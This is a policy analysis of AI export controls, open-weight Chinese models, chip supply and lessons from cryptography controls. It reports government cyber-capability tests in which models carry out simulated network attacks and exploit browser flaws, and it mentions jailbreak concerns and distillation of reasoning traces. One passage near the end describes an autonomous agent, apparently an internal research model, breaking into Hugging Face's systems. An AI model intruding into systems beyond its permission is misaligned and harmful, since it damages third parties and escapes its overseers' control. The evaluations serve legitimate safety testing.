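Better software can't remove the limit on Huawei's chip production. Even if tuning doubled the useful work each Ascend chip does, which would be a remarkable success, Huawei's output in 2026 would rise only from under 4 per cent of Nvidia's to under 8 per cent. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so better software would make its customers more productive but wouldn't increase their number.

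This cooperation does not depend on publication, since DeepSeek or a closed laboratory could give Huawei its weights in private. Publication matters more to smaller chipmakers such as Iluvatar CoreX, which may have no leading laboratory as a partner, and to outside programmers who improve the routines for their own use. It also helps Nvidia, because a customer who picks a Chinese model has little need to pick a Chinese chip. CAISI published its results with GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's chips about three weeks after the model's release.

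### How far the free models trail

Foreign buyers will prefer a free model to an American service only if it is good enough for their work. Most tests measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as the new open one and counting the months between their releases.

In July 2026, UK AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyberattack skills. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded novice to specialist with ten years' experience. It also tested them on simulated networks, including The Last Ones, an imitation corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February,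 but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open models of January to September 2025.

UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. It probably underrated the open models slightly, since it did not try to maximize their performance. It also warned that it could not predict from the estimate whether open models would match the large advance that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

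The institute then tested Kimi K3 with CAISI, while Moonshot was still the only company hosting it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. For each flaw, the model earns points for every stage it completes on the way to a full attack, in which it can run any code on the victim's machine.

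| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Full attacks on the 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones in ten attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Its single complete run shows that it can attack a small, badly defended network without human help once someone has let it in. Real networks are harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route planted by its designers. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so ordinary customers would not get the same help from them. K3's overall cyber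 rating is uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

A month later, test results for GLM-5.3 resolved part of the question UK AISI had left open. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In July, CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent. Different testers' scores are not strictly comparable, but these suggest that GLM-5.3, an open model, had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, the leading closed model in April, and was well behind Mythos 5, the leading closed model in June. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They write for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's own index, reports a less flattering result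 for GLM-5.3.

Estimates for general ability differ more. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, because its questions are available.

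CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On GPQA, a public test, it scored 91.4 per cent against 92.9 for Mythos Preview. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7 per cent against 80.1 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. Grogan's claim of parity is about right for the easier public tests but wrong for the harder private ones.

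The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, if models are improving faster. Epoch AI's figure of four months corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be "actually widening".

### Free models and dependence on American chips

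For many foreign buyers, a model six months behind is good enough if it costs less. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI's longest runs on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

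The open model is not always cheaper. Max Weinbach, an analyst quoted by MarketWatch, considers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna both better and cheaper than K3. But the competition is close enough to worry people in Washington. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of relying on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The House Homeland Security Committee goes further and sees a plan to create dependence on China, quoting researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

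A country that replaces an American service with K3 no longer needs an American company's permission to use the model, but it does need at least sixteen H200s or similar chips, and far more to serve a whole civil service. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run leading models. They think smaller states can realistically control where a model runs and what happens to their data, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad, so for now most of these states will run their Chinese models on American hardware.

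Open-weight models weaken the leverage the United States has over third countries through access to models, but may strengthen its leverage through chips. A government that switches from a hosted service to an open-weight model has to buy or rent the chips that the provider used to supply, and Washington can still set conditions on those chips. This leverage will weaken if Huawei begins to export chips in large quantities, or if small models become good enough for most government work.

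### Which aims the routes reach

| Route | Aim it touches | How far it weakens the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading a model instead of training one | Slowing a rival's training | Considerably when American companies published the best open models; little now that the best are Chinese |
| Running models on few or ordinary chips | Limiting how widely a rival can run models | Almost completely for single copies and small models; much less for mass use of the largest |
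| Distillation and shared research | Slowing a rival's training | Probably by a few times the rival's computing, mostly through closed models |
| Tuning published models for Chinese chips | Limiting how widely a rival can run models; keeping other countries reliant | Modestly, while Huawei can't make enough chips |
| Free models for third countries | Keeping other countries reliant | Reliance on American models falls; reliance on American chips remains and may grow |

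Chip controls never served the fourth aim, keeping one dangerous capability from foreigners. That aim depends on the lag between closed and open models, which is roughly how long an order to withhold a model can keep its abilities scarce. For cyberattacks, the lag is four to seven months by the 2026 estimates.

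## Controls on the models themselves, January 2025 to December 2026

As long as the best open models trail the best closed ones by several months, a government that withholds a closed model can hope to keep that model's abilities scarce for about that long. The United States has tried this twice. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a general rule for the weights of the most advanced closed models, which the government never enforced. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered one company to keep two models from foreigners, then withdrew the order after 18 days. In October 2026 China proposed its own controls, which may also apply to open releases.

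### The rule on weights

The 2025 control on weights was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would also have capped chip exports to most countries. It added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Department's control list, covering the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless the developer had published them. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the threshold was about 2.6 times that amount. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40 per cent efficiency would take almost ten months to reach it.

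BIS used computation as a proxy for ability because the two generally rise together and because developers fix a computing budget before they start training. It set the threshold above most models of the day because officials thought it would be useless to control weaker models, which were already on computers around the world and available from foreign suppliers. They expected the next generation to give much more help to people planning attacks.

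An exporter would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. Officials would have refused licences by default for most destinations, because weights are easy to copy and a leak could be permanent. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 friendly countries, such as Japan and Germany, could have received the weights without a licence if they took prescribed security measures. This exemption would have applied almost anywhere outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule would also have covered weights that foreigners trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls.

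BIS put no new restrictions on foreigners who used a model through an app or a programming interface, and it exempted foreign employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the listed countries. Officials wanted the rest of the world to benefit from the best models while the files stayed in secure places.

### How a foreign release could shrink the control

Published weights were exempt however much computing had gone into training them. A company would therefore have needed a licence to give controlled weights to a bank in Brazil, but not to publish the same weights for anyone to download. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. It also valued what small companies and safety researchers did with open weights. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and promised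 to keep watching.

People who built on published weights also had some protection. Someone who took an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could train it with another 5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of the original amount, and keep the result private without making it subject to the controls.

BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open model, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a better one. The government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, and the Department of Energy would judge which open model was the most powerful.

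The developer's nationality did not affect whether a model counted as published. Suppose American companies held three closed models, trained with 1.5, 3 and 6 × 10²⁶ operations, each more capable than the one before. All three would need export licences. If a Chinese laboratory then published a model slightly better than the second, only the third would still need one. This change would not require a decision by any American official, and it would be permanent because a published model cannot be recalled. A foreign government could therefore have raised the lower limit of the American control by paying its developers to publish stronger models.

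The legal text was less clear than BIS's explanation of it. A note to the entry exempted models trained with fewer operations than "the number needed" to train one as capable as the best published model. That wording works if open developers need about as much computing as closed ones. A week after the rule took effect, DeepSeek published R1, which it had trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. On a literal reading of the note, R1's release would have exempted no controlled models, because they had all used far more computing, but on BIS's explanation it would have exempted any closed model less capable than R1.

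Under the second interpretation, the control covered only closed models that were more capable than the best open ones. According to the 2026 estimates, closed models were four to eight months ahead for most purposes, so the rule would have applied to few models except recent ones.

Officials never had to settle the meaning, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. Those complaints applied more to the caps on chips than to the control on weights, but the department dropped both. For the next thirteen months the United States had no control specific to AI models.

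### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had built Fable 5, the public version, on Mythos 5, a more capable cybersecurity system. Officials cited a possible "jailbreak", a way past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks.

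The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because, in Khawam's account, it could not check each user's nationality in real time. A network address indicates a user's rough location but not their citizenship. The order denied access to a French student in Chicago but not to an American on holiday in Paris. Many people also use Claude through another company's product, so Anthropic may know the company but not the user.

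The order therefore cut off Americans it was not meant to affect, including any who were using the models to find and repair flaws in their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality. The June order covered both ordinary users and Anthropic's foreign staff, neither of whom would have been a problem under the 2025 framework.

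Z.ai released an open alternative, GLM-5.2, the day after the order, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published another, based on Alibaba's Qwen, a day later. Developers need weeks or months to prepare a model, so the order can't have prompted either release, although it gave Z.ai a good selling point.

GLM-5.2 did not replace what the order withheld, since it was much weaker at attacking software in government tests. During the 18 days the order lasted, foreigners could download a good general model but not one with the ability that worried officials. Z.ai narrowed the gap in August with GLM-5.3.

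The restriction ended on 30 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security risks and deal with them, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell the government about any malicious activity it found. Access began to return on 1 July.

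None of these commitments, as reported, depends on a user's nationality, so the government gave up trying to exclude foreigners and accepted closer supervision of all users. Anthropic could offer this supervision only because it runs the models itself. A developer that has published a model can't monitor misuse on other people's computers, so it has much less to offer in a similar bargain.

### Whether using a model is an export

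Officials had treated typing a question into a hosted model as the start of an export, but the law probably did not allow them to. Anthropic's customers receive a model's answers but not its weights or code.

A model's answer can contain controlled technology, such as a restricted design, and sending it to a customer abroad might itself be an export. That is a reason to control certain answers, but the June order covered every use of the two models, including homework help.

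Earlier practice also counts against the order. In a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS said that a company that only provides computing capacity over the internet is not exporting anything to the user. The 2025 framework left hosted access unrestricted, although BIS presented this as a policy choice and did not say it lacked the power to restrict it. The House of Representatives voted in January 2026 to bring remote use of chips under export control, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not clearly cover it. When BIS restricted rented computing in November, it required a licence for the chips that go into a data centre, so it did not need to call the rental an export.

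The case for the order is based on its purpose. A foreigner who wants to attack a hospital's network needs the model's capabilities, and hosted access provides them without the need to find chips. A rule that stopped the export of the model file but allowed unlimited use of the model would do more to protect Anthropic's property than to protect the hospital. BIS's power to write to a single company is useful in an emergency, but it applies only to exports, so it does not settle whether hosted access counts as an export.

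Anthropic complied, and the withdrawal of the order left the question open. The next company to receive such a letter will have the same doubts about its legality and the same difficulty identifying foreigners.

### Chinese open models and the distillation dispute

In July the American debate turned to models coming into the country. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July, according to Sharma. The Chinese government could still have stopped the release during those 11 days, when Moonshot was the only host, but nobody could stop it once the weights were out.

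Some American officials suggested they would soon restrict Chinese open models, including through export controls, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Technology companies campaigned against a ban, most famously in an industry letter. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, would be "a terrible idea". But it objects to excusing them from requirements to reduce risk, since people can do foreseeable harm with an open model as well as a closed one. Such requirements would be hard to enforce against a laboratory in Beijing, so much of the burden would probably fall on American companies that host or adapt the models.

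Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposed a ban and also called for a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread widely, and for an end to export controls that fail in their aims and have serious side effects. It was answering a critic who had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. That criticism has some force for a company that has to recover the cost of training from customers, but less for Alibaba, which publishes models partly to sell the computing that runs them.

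Export controls were not well suited to this purpose because they restrict what leaves the country. One possibility was the Entity List, the blacklist BIS had used against Chinese chip designers. American suppliers generally need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to a listed company. BIS had listed Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company was still publishing strong models in 2026. Listing Moonshot as well would have made it harder for Moonshot to get American equipment and might have deterred American partners. It would not in itself have forbidden anyone in the United States to download a model the company had already posted.

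The government would need another power to prohibit the use of Chinese weights. The Commerce Department has one that covers foreign technology that endangers American communications, and in 2024 it banned sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. Officials could also cut off the regular updates Kaspersky sent its customers, but a downloaded model needs no updates. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could carry out a ban on open-weight models at all. The American government could probably stop large American hosts from offering K3, but it would have much more trouble finding a copy on an engineer's hard drive, or recognising K3 after somebody had retrained and renamed it.

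A ban would also need to define openness. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* places open-weight models between closed services and full releases, which typically also include training data and code. Licences vary as well. GLM-5.2's has almost no conditions, while K3's restricts large hosts.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation or issued a general policy on it. Zhou describes a narrower response consisting of bans on government purchases, support for American open models and technical defences by the companies.

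Anthropic's new defences were meant to protect the reasoning its models write before they answer, which is especially useful for training another model. That month it said people had made industrial-scale attempts to extract this reasoning. It introduced a feature called "preserved thinking", which limits users' ability to alter the record of a conversation. According to Zhou, this makes the reasoning harder to collect in an organised form. Anthropic also separated its models more strictly from one another.

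These measures work at the hosted service, where distillation happens. A legal ban on distillation would add penalties, as the House committees want, but the people responsible reportedly use false accounts and are mostly beyond the reach of American courts. Neither these measures nor a ban can remove what Chinese laboratories have already copied into models that anyone can download.

### China's draft catalogue

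On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. China has used this catalogue strategically before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the restricted list, which gave it a say in the sale.

The draft adds 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports 14 additions to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. The prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, vital information infrastructure or core government work. Few companies would want to publish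 those models, so the restricted list is likely to matter more to commercial developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot.

China's proposals cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Moonshot could answer a Brazilian customer's questions from a server in China without a licence, but might need one to install the same model on a server in São Paulo. American rules make it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips overseas. The Chinese rules could also make rented chips harder to use, because the companies have to put their model weights on the rented machines.

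The two governments thus treat the same activities differently:

| Activity | American framework, January 2025 | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses a hosted model | Free | Licence needed | Free |
| The developer puts closed weights on a foreign server | Licence needed above 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions | Licence needed if a foreign person receives them | Covered if the model contains listed technology |
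| The developer publishes new weights | Free | Not at issue, since both models were closed | Probably needs a licence if the model contains listed technology |

The last entry in the Chinese column matters most for open-weight strategies, and it is partly inferred. The draft exempts technology that is already public and provides simplified licences for open-source exports. The exemption clearly protects someone who passes on an old Qwen model, but it is less help to a developer with new weights, because they are not public until release. The simplified licence also suggests that some open-source exports would need permission, since it would otherwise have little purpose. The most natural reading is that a first release would need a licence if the model contained listed technology, but that the procedure would be lighter than usual.

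The exemption could also be read to cover the first release, if posting weights on an open website makes them public technology at once. Publication takes ordinary software outside the American rules in much the same way. Developers could not plan with confidence until a final catalogue excluded one of these readings. The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November.

The form of the licence will matter almost as much as the requirement to get one. China's ordinary procedure is designed for sales. The exporter first asks for approval in principle, which can take 30 working days, then signs a contract with the buyer and applies for the licence, which can take another 15. A developer who posts weights has no buyer to sign a contract with. If the same periods applied to open releases, they could add about two months to a lag of four to eight months. A simplified licence that took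 a few days would make little difference unless officials began to refuse applications.

Part of the new system is already in effect. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October. Registration gives officials notice of a transfer, so they could intervene informally even if it doesn't require a licence.

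Chinese accounts play down the draft. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as routine management not directed at any country, and analysts quoted by Global Times say companies can still export restricted technology if they follow the rules. AsiaOne presents the draft as part of the rivalry with Washington. The contents fit both descriptions. Three months after Xi Jinping urged other countries to encourage open source, his government proposed controls that would let it approve open releases one at a time without giving up its policy of promoting them.

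Strict Chinese licensing of model releases would make American model controls more effective. If the Chinese government had refused to let Z.ai publish GLM-5.3, criminals and foreign governments would have waited longer for a free model with comparable capabilities. Chinese agencies could still have obtained the weights privately, so the delay would have affected third parties far more than China.

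### What American law allows

The United States could try to license first releases too, but it would have to change its regulations. The 2025 framework explicitly applied the exclusion for published material to model weights. BIS could write an exception to that exclusion for AI models, as it has for some encryption software.

The exclusion covers only material that people may freely pass on, so it may not extend to every open-weight model. A model under the MIT licence plainly qualifies. A model whose licence let people download the weights but not share copies probably would not. K3's terms fall between the two, since charging large hosts restricts their business more than the spread of the weights. American developers who want the exclusion to cover their models have a reason to choose simple licences.

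A rule against publishing model weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. In Peter Junger's case, an appeals court held that source code has some protection as speech because programmers use it to communicate. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights, because nobody writes them or reads them through, and K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. They resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and the judges in Daniel Bernstein's case expressly took no position on whether object code is protected.

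However, researchers study weights to find out how a model works, and a developer who publishes them shares a scientific result that others can test. People also use the text a model produces to express themselves. A court could therefore find that a ban on release burdens speech even if it decided that the weights alone are not speech.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similarly divided conclusion. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they also consider restrictions on open release or hosted access a prior restraint on speech. They want to find lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the obstacles. They argue that Congress would have to provide the authority and that the agency in charge would have to work fast.

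Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. A system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and court review would answer the objections in Bernstein's case, and companies would find it easier to accept. The June order to Anthropic would be a poor template for such a system. It took effect overnight, and the export statute still exempts most licensing decisions from the usual forms of judicial review.

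Foreign releases would weaken the government's position in such a case. The court in Junger's case said that officials would have to show that the harm is real and that the rule reduces it. If anyone could already download a comparable Chinese model, a judge might well question whether stopping an American developer from publishing its own would reduce the harm. The government would have a stronger argument for restricting a model that was clearly ahead of every open one, which is also where the 2025 framework set its threshold.

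Restrictions on Chinese weights raise a different problem, because Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or shut it down in the United States, largely because the app collected data on tens of millions of Americans. An open-weight model running on an American company's own server does not have to send data to its developer. The government would therefore have to justify a restriction by other dangers, such as hidden flaws in the model or its usefulness to attackers.

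### Where a control can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments choose the right chokepoints. The events of 2025 and 2026 suggest that much depends on how far a model has travelled, and on which government has power over the company that holds it at that stage:

| Stage | Who can intervene | What recent experience suggests |
|---|---|---|
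| Training | Governments that control the supply of chips | Slows a rival, especially on the largest runs |
| Hosted use of a closed model | The developer and its own government | Works within hours, but the June order also cut off Americans |
| First release of weights | The developer's own government | American rules leave it free; the Chinese draft may require a licence |
| Hosting of published weights by other companies | The government of the country where the host operates | Could limit large services that need many chips |
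| Private copies | Nobody, reliably | A ban would reach only people who obey it or get caught |

The US government can act at the first two stages against American companies and, through chip controls, against many foreign ones. It has no authority over the first release of a Chinese model, after which the weights cannot be recalled. The Chinese government has that authority but until now has seldom wanted to use it.

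Distillation connects the second stage to the third, because a developer can publish a model trained on a hosted model's answers. The American company hosting the original model can interrupt this only while the developer is still querying that model, so the company's fraud checks may protect its models' abilities better than a later export order could.

After a model is published, governments can still exert some control at the fourth stage, because hosting a model as large as K3 for many customers takes a lot of chips. Governments can find businesses of that size and impose conditions on them, such as screening customers or refusing requests for attack tools. Those conditions wouldn't reach an intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group that buys the two servers needed to run K3, or anyone who can make do with a model small enough to run on a laptop.

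## What the cryptography record predicts for AI policy, and where the comparison fails

Critics of AI export controls often expect them to fail as the encryption rules did. *Because We Can* (Weeraman, 2026) argues that strong encryption was already available abroad, so the rules bound only American sellers and their foreign customers, and that governments are now making the same mistake with AI. Weeraman recalls buying a T-shirt about 25 years ago from the makers of OpenBSD, a free operating system. It was printed with the source code of a cipher written in Germany, which American law would have treated as a weapon if it had been written in the United States.

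The encryption record supports several separate predictions about AI, and some may come true while others fail:

| Prediction | Why it held for cryptography | What would refute it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Publication defeats software controls first | Nobody could recall a posted program, and the American rules exempted printed code | A government makes a widely downloaded model scarce again |
| Foreign supply, more than court rulings, forces liberalization | Exporters could point to foreign rivals, and no final judgment struck down the rules | A court ruling ends a control, or Washington keeps one for a year after foreigners can download an equally capable model |
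| Weakened export versions leave lasting harm | Programmers built weak options into shared protocols, where attackers could still use them in 2015 | Features added for export reasons come and go without leaving flaws that attackers can use |
| Controls shrink to notices and named destinations | Officials still wanted information, and still wanted to exclude a few countries and most government buyers | Governments license model releases for years and regularly refuse them |
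| Controls on scarce hardware outlast controls on code | Officials can stop a crate more easily than a file | Washington drops the chip rules but keeps a rule on weights, or uncontrolled chips become good and plentiful enough to replace Nvidia's |

### Publication

The United States and China have so far conceded that they can't control what is already public. The American framework of 2025 and China's draft catalogue both exempt published material. China's exemption includes academic papers, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

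Publishing a description reveals less about a closed model than it did about a cipher. Once academics had described a cipher, any competent programmer could rebuild it. A laboratory can describe a model in detail while keeping the weights secret, and a reader would still need thousands of chips to train an equivalent. The weights are also too large to carry abroad in a book. At one character per parameter and 3,000 characters a page, Kimi K3 would fill more than 900 million pages. A closed model's abilities therefore become public mainly when a competitor trains and publishes a comparable model, which in 2026 generally took four to eight months.

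### Foreign supply and the courts

No court has yet ended an AI export control. The Trump administration abandoned the 2025 framework and withdrew its June 2026 order to Anthropic without a judgment against either.

It is much less clear that foreign supply caused the June reversal. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But GLM-5.2, the open model released the next day, was much worse than the withheld models at attacking software. Anthropic's security commitments and the order's effect on Americans explain the reversal at least as well.

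The chip controls are evidence against the prediction. Washington opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, although Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Foreign competition can hardly have forced that decision. The main pressure to relax cryptography controls in the 1990s also came from American companies that wanted to sell abroad, and they could argue persuasively that foreign products were already available. The most likely common factor is domestic commercial pressure, which can succeed even when foreign substitutes are poor.

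A better test would be a second order like the one to Anthropic, covering an ability that an open model already offers. If the prediction is right, the order would be hard to defend, and the government would withdraw it within months.

### Weakened versions

Nvidia's A800 and H20 are the obvious counterparts of the 40-bit browser, since Nvidia designed both chips to fit under American export limits. But a slow chip only makes its owner's work take longer and cost more, while export-grade encryption left Americans as well as foreigners open to attacks such as FREAK and Logjam.

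Proposals to build controls into chips, such as the location checks in the Chip Security Act, carry more of that risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends security features in chips' firmware, the built-in software that runs them, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends chips that can attest to what they are running. An attacker who found a flaw in such a feature might track or disable chips in an American hospital as easily as in a Chinese laboratory. Data centres keep hardware for years, so the flaw could remain in use after the policy ended. Congress has not yet required these features, and this prediction remains untested for AI.

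The commercial harm may fade sooner. Lewis, a critic of the chip controls, says in *H200* that foreign firms were displacing American software makers until the encryption restrictions ended, and that the Americans then outcompeted them.

### Notices instead of licences

American officials used to require a licence to publish encryption code, then changed the rule to require only a notice. China is moving towards a similar system by adding a notice requirement where developers had been free to publish.

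Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, described the plan in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post about China's supposed "AI ban". Developers who want to publish restricted AI technology as open source would automatically get a licence almost as soon as they reported the release. The draft's numerical criteria include training with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than two trillion parameters, and ability ranked in the world's top ten. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold.

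The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could publish their models and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) dates the post to 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, and reports that neither company immediately replied to questions. If the claim is accurate, registration took less than a week, while China's ordinary licensing procedure could take about two months. The post was meant to reassure, and two quick approvals do not show how officials would treat a model that worried them.

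Chinese officials want the registrations so they know what companies plan to export, much as the Pentagon wanted reports on encryption sales after 2000. But an American programmer could send the notice when posting the code online, while a Chinese developer has to register first.

Model controls in the United States have moved in the same direction. The June order ended with Anthropic promising to report malicious activity. The November 2026 rule, however, tightened chip controls by requiring licences for more sales.

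### Hardware and code

The cryptography record only modestly supports the prediction that hardware controls last longer than software controls, because the reform of 2000 freed both together for most private buyers. The prediction therefore depends more on how easy hardware is to police than on how long controls on cryptographic hardware lasted.

The AI record supports it more strongly. The chip rules have lasted for more than four years, while BIS never enforced its rule on weights and withdrew its order to Anthropic after 18 days. But a control can remain in force while achieving less. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), written when the first chip controls were new, argued that these controls might restrict the training of large models but would not necessarily stop people from running or adapting a model once its weights were available. That is roughly what has happened with single copies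 and small models.

### Where AI differs from encryption

Encryption ran on any personal computer of the 1990s, so a user needed only the download. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a user who downloads K3 still needs at least sixteen H200s, and that Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips. Governments can therefore still limit large-scale use of a model after its publication, which they could not do with PGP. This difference matters much less for models that can run on a laptop.

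Good ciphers also go out of date more slowly than AI models. Someone who installed a program with 90-bit keys in 1996 had little reason to replace its cipher for 20 years, but developers surpass a leading model within months. A country that relies on free models needs somebody to keep publishing new ones, and each may cost over a thousand times as much as Germany's grant to GnuPG. Continuing government support therefore matters more for open models than it did for free encryption.

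Because models become outdated quickly, even a short delay in their spread can be useful to a government. Keeping a new model's hacking abilities scarce for six months gives software companies time to fix the flaws it can find. But the government has to secure that delay again for each new generation of models, and attackers can still use last year's model against companies that haven't updated their software.

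People mostly use encryption to protect themselves. Its spread made work harder for spies and the police, but one person's encrypted e-mail seldom endangered anyone else. Some abilities of AI models, by contrast, are directly useful in attacks, as GLM-5.3's work on Firefox showed. The argument that wide access makes everyone safer was strong for encryption, but it therefore needs separate evidence for AI.

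In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into systems at the model-sharing website Hugging Face. According to Commey, the company's staff first tried to reconstruct the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, a published model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own internal research models. Both the attack and the defence used AI without the safeguards of a public service, but only the defenders needed a published model to do so.

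Encryption was also easier to supply than advanced AI chips are. A new competitor in encryption needed only months of programming, so foreign products came from dozens of countries. Advanced AI chips depend on a few factories and a few suppliers of machines and memory, and even Huawei can't make enough of them.

Germany promised in 1999 not to restrict encryption, and later governments could not have withdrawn the encryption program GnuPG because anyone could copy and change it. The Chinese government has made no such promise about models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's July speech called for openness and then for "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Foreign supply did the most damage to the encryption controls because it came from so many countries, whereas most leading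 open models come from companies under one government, China's.

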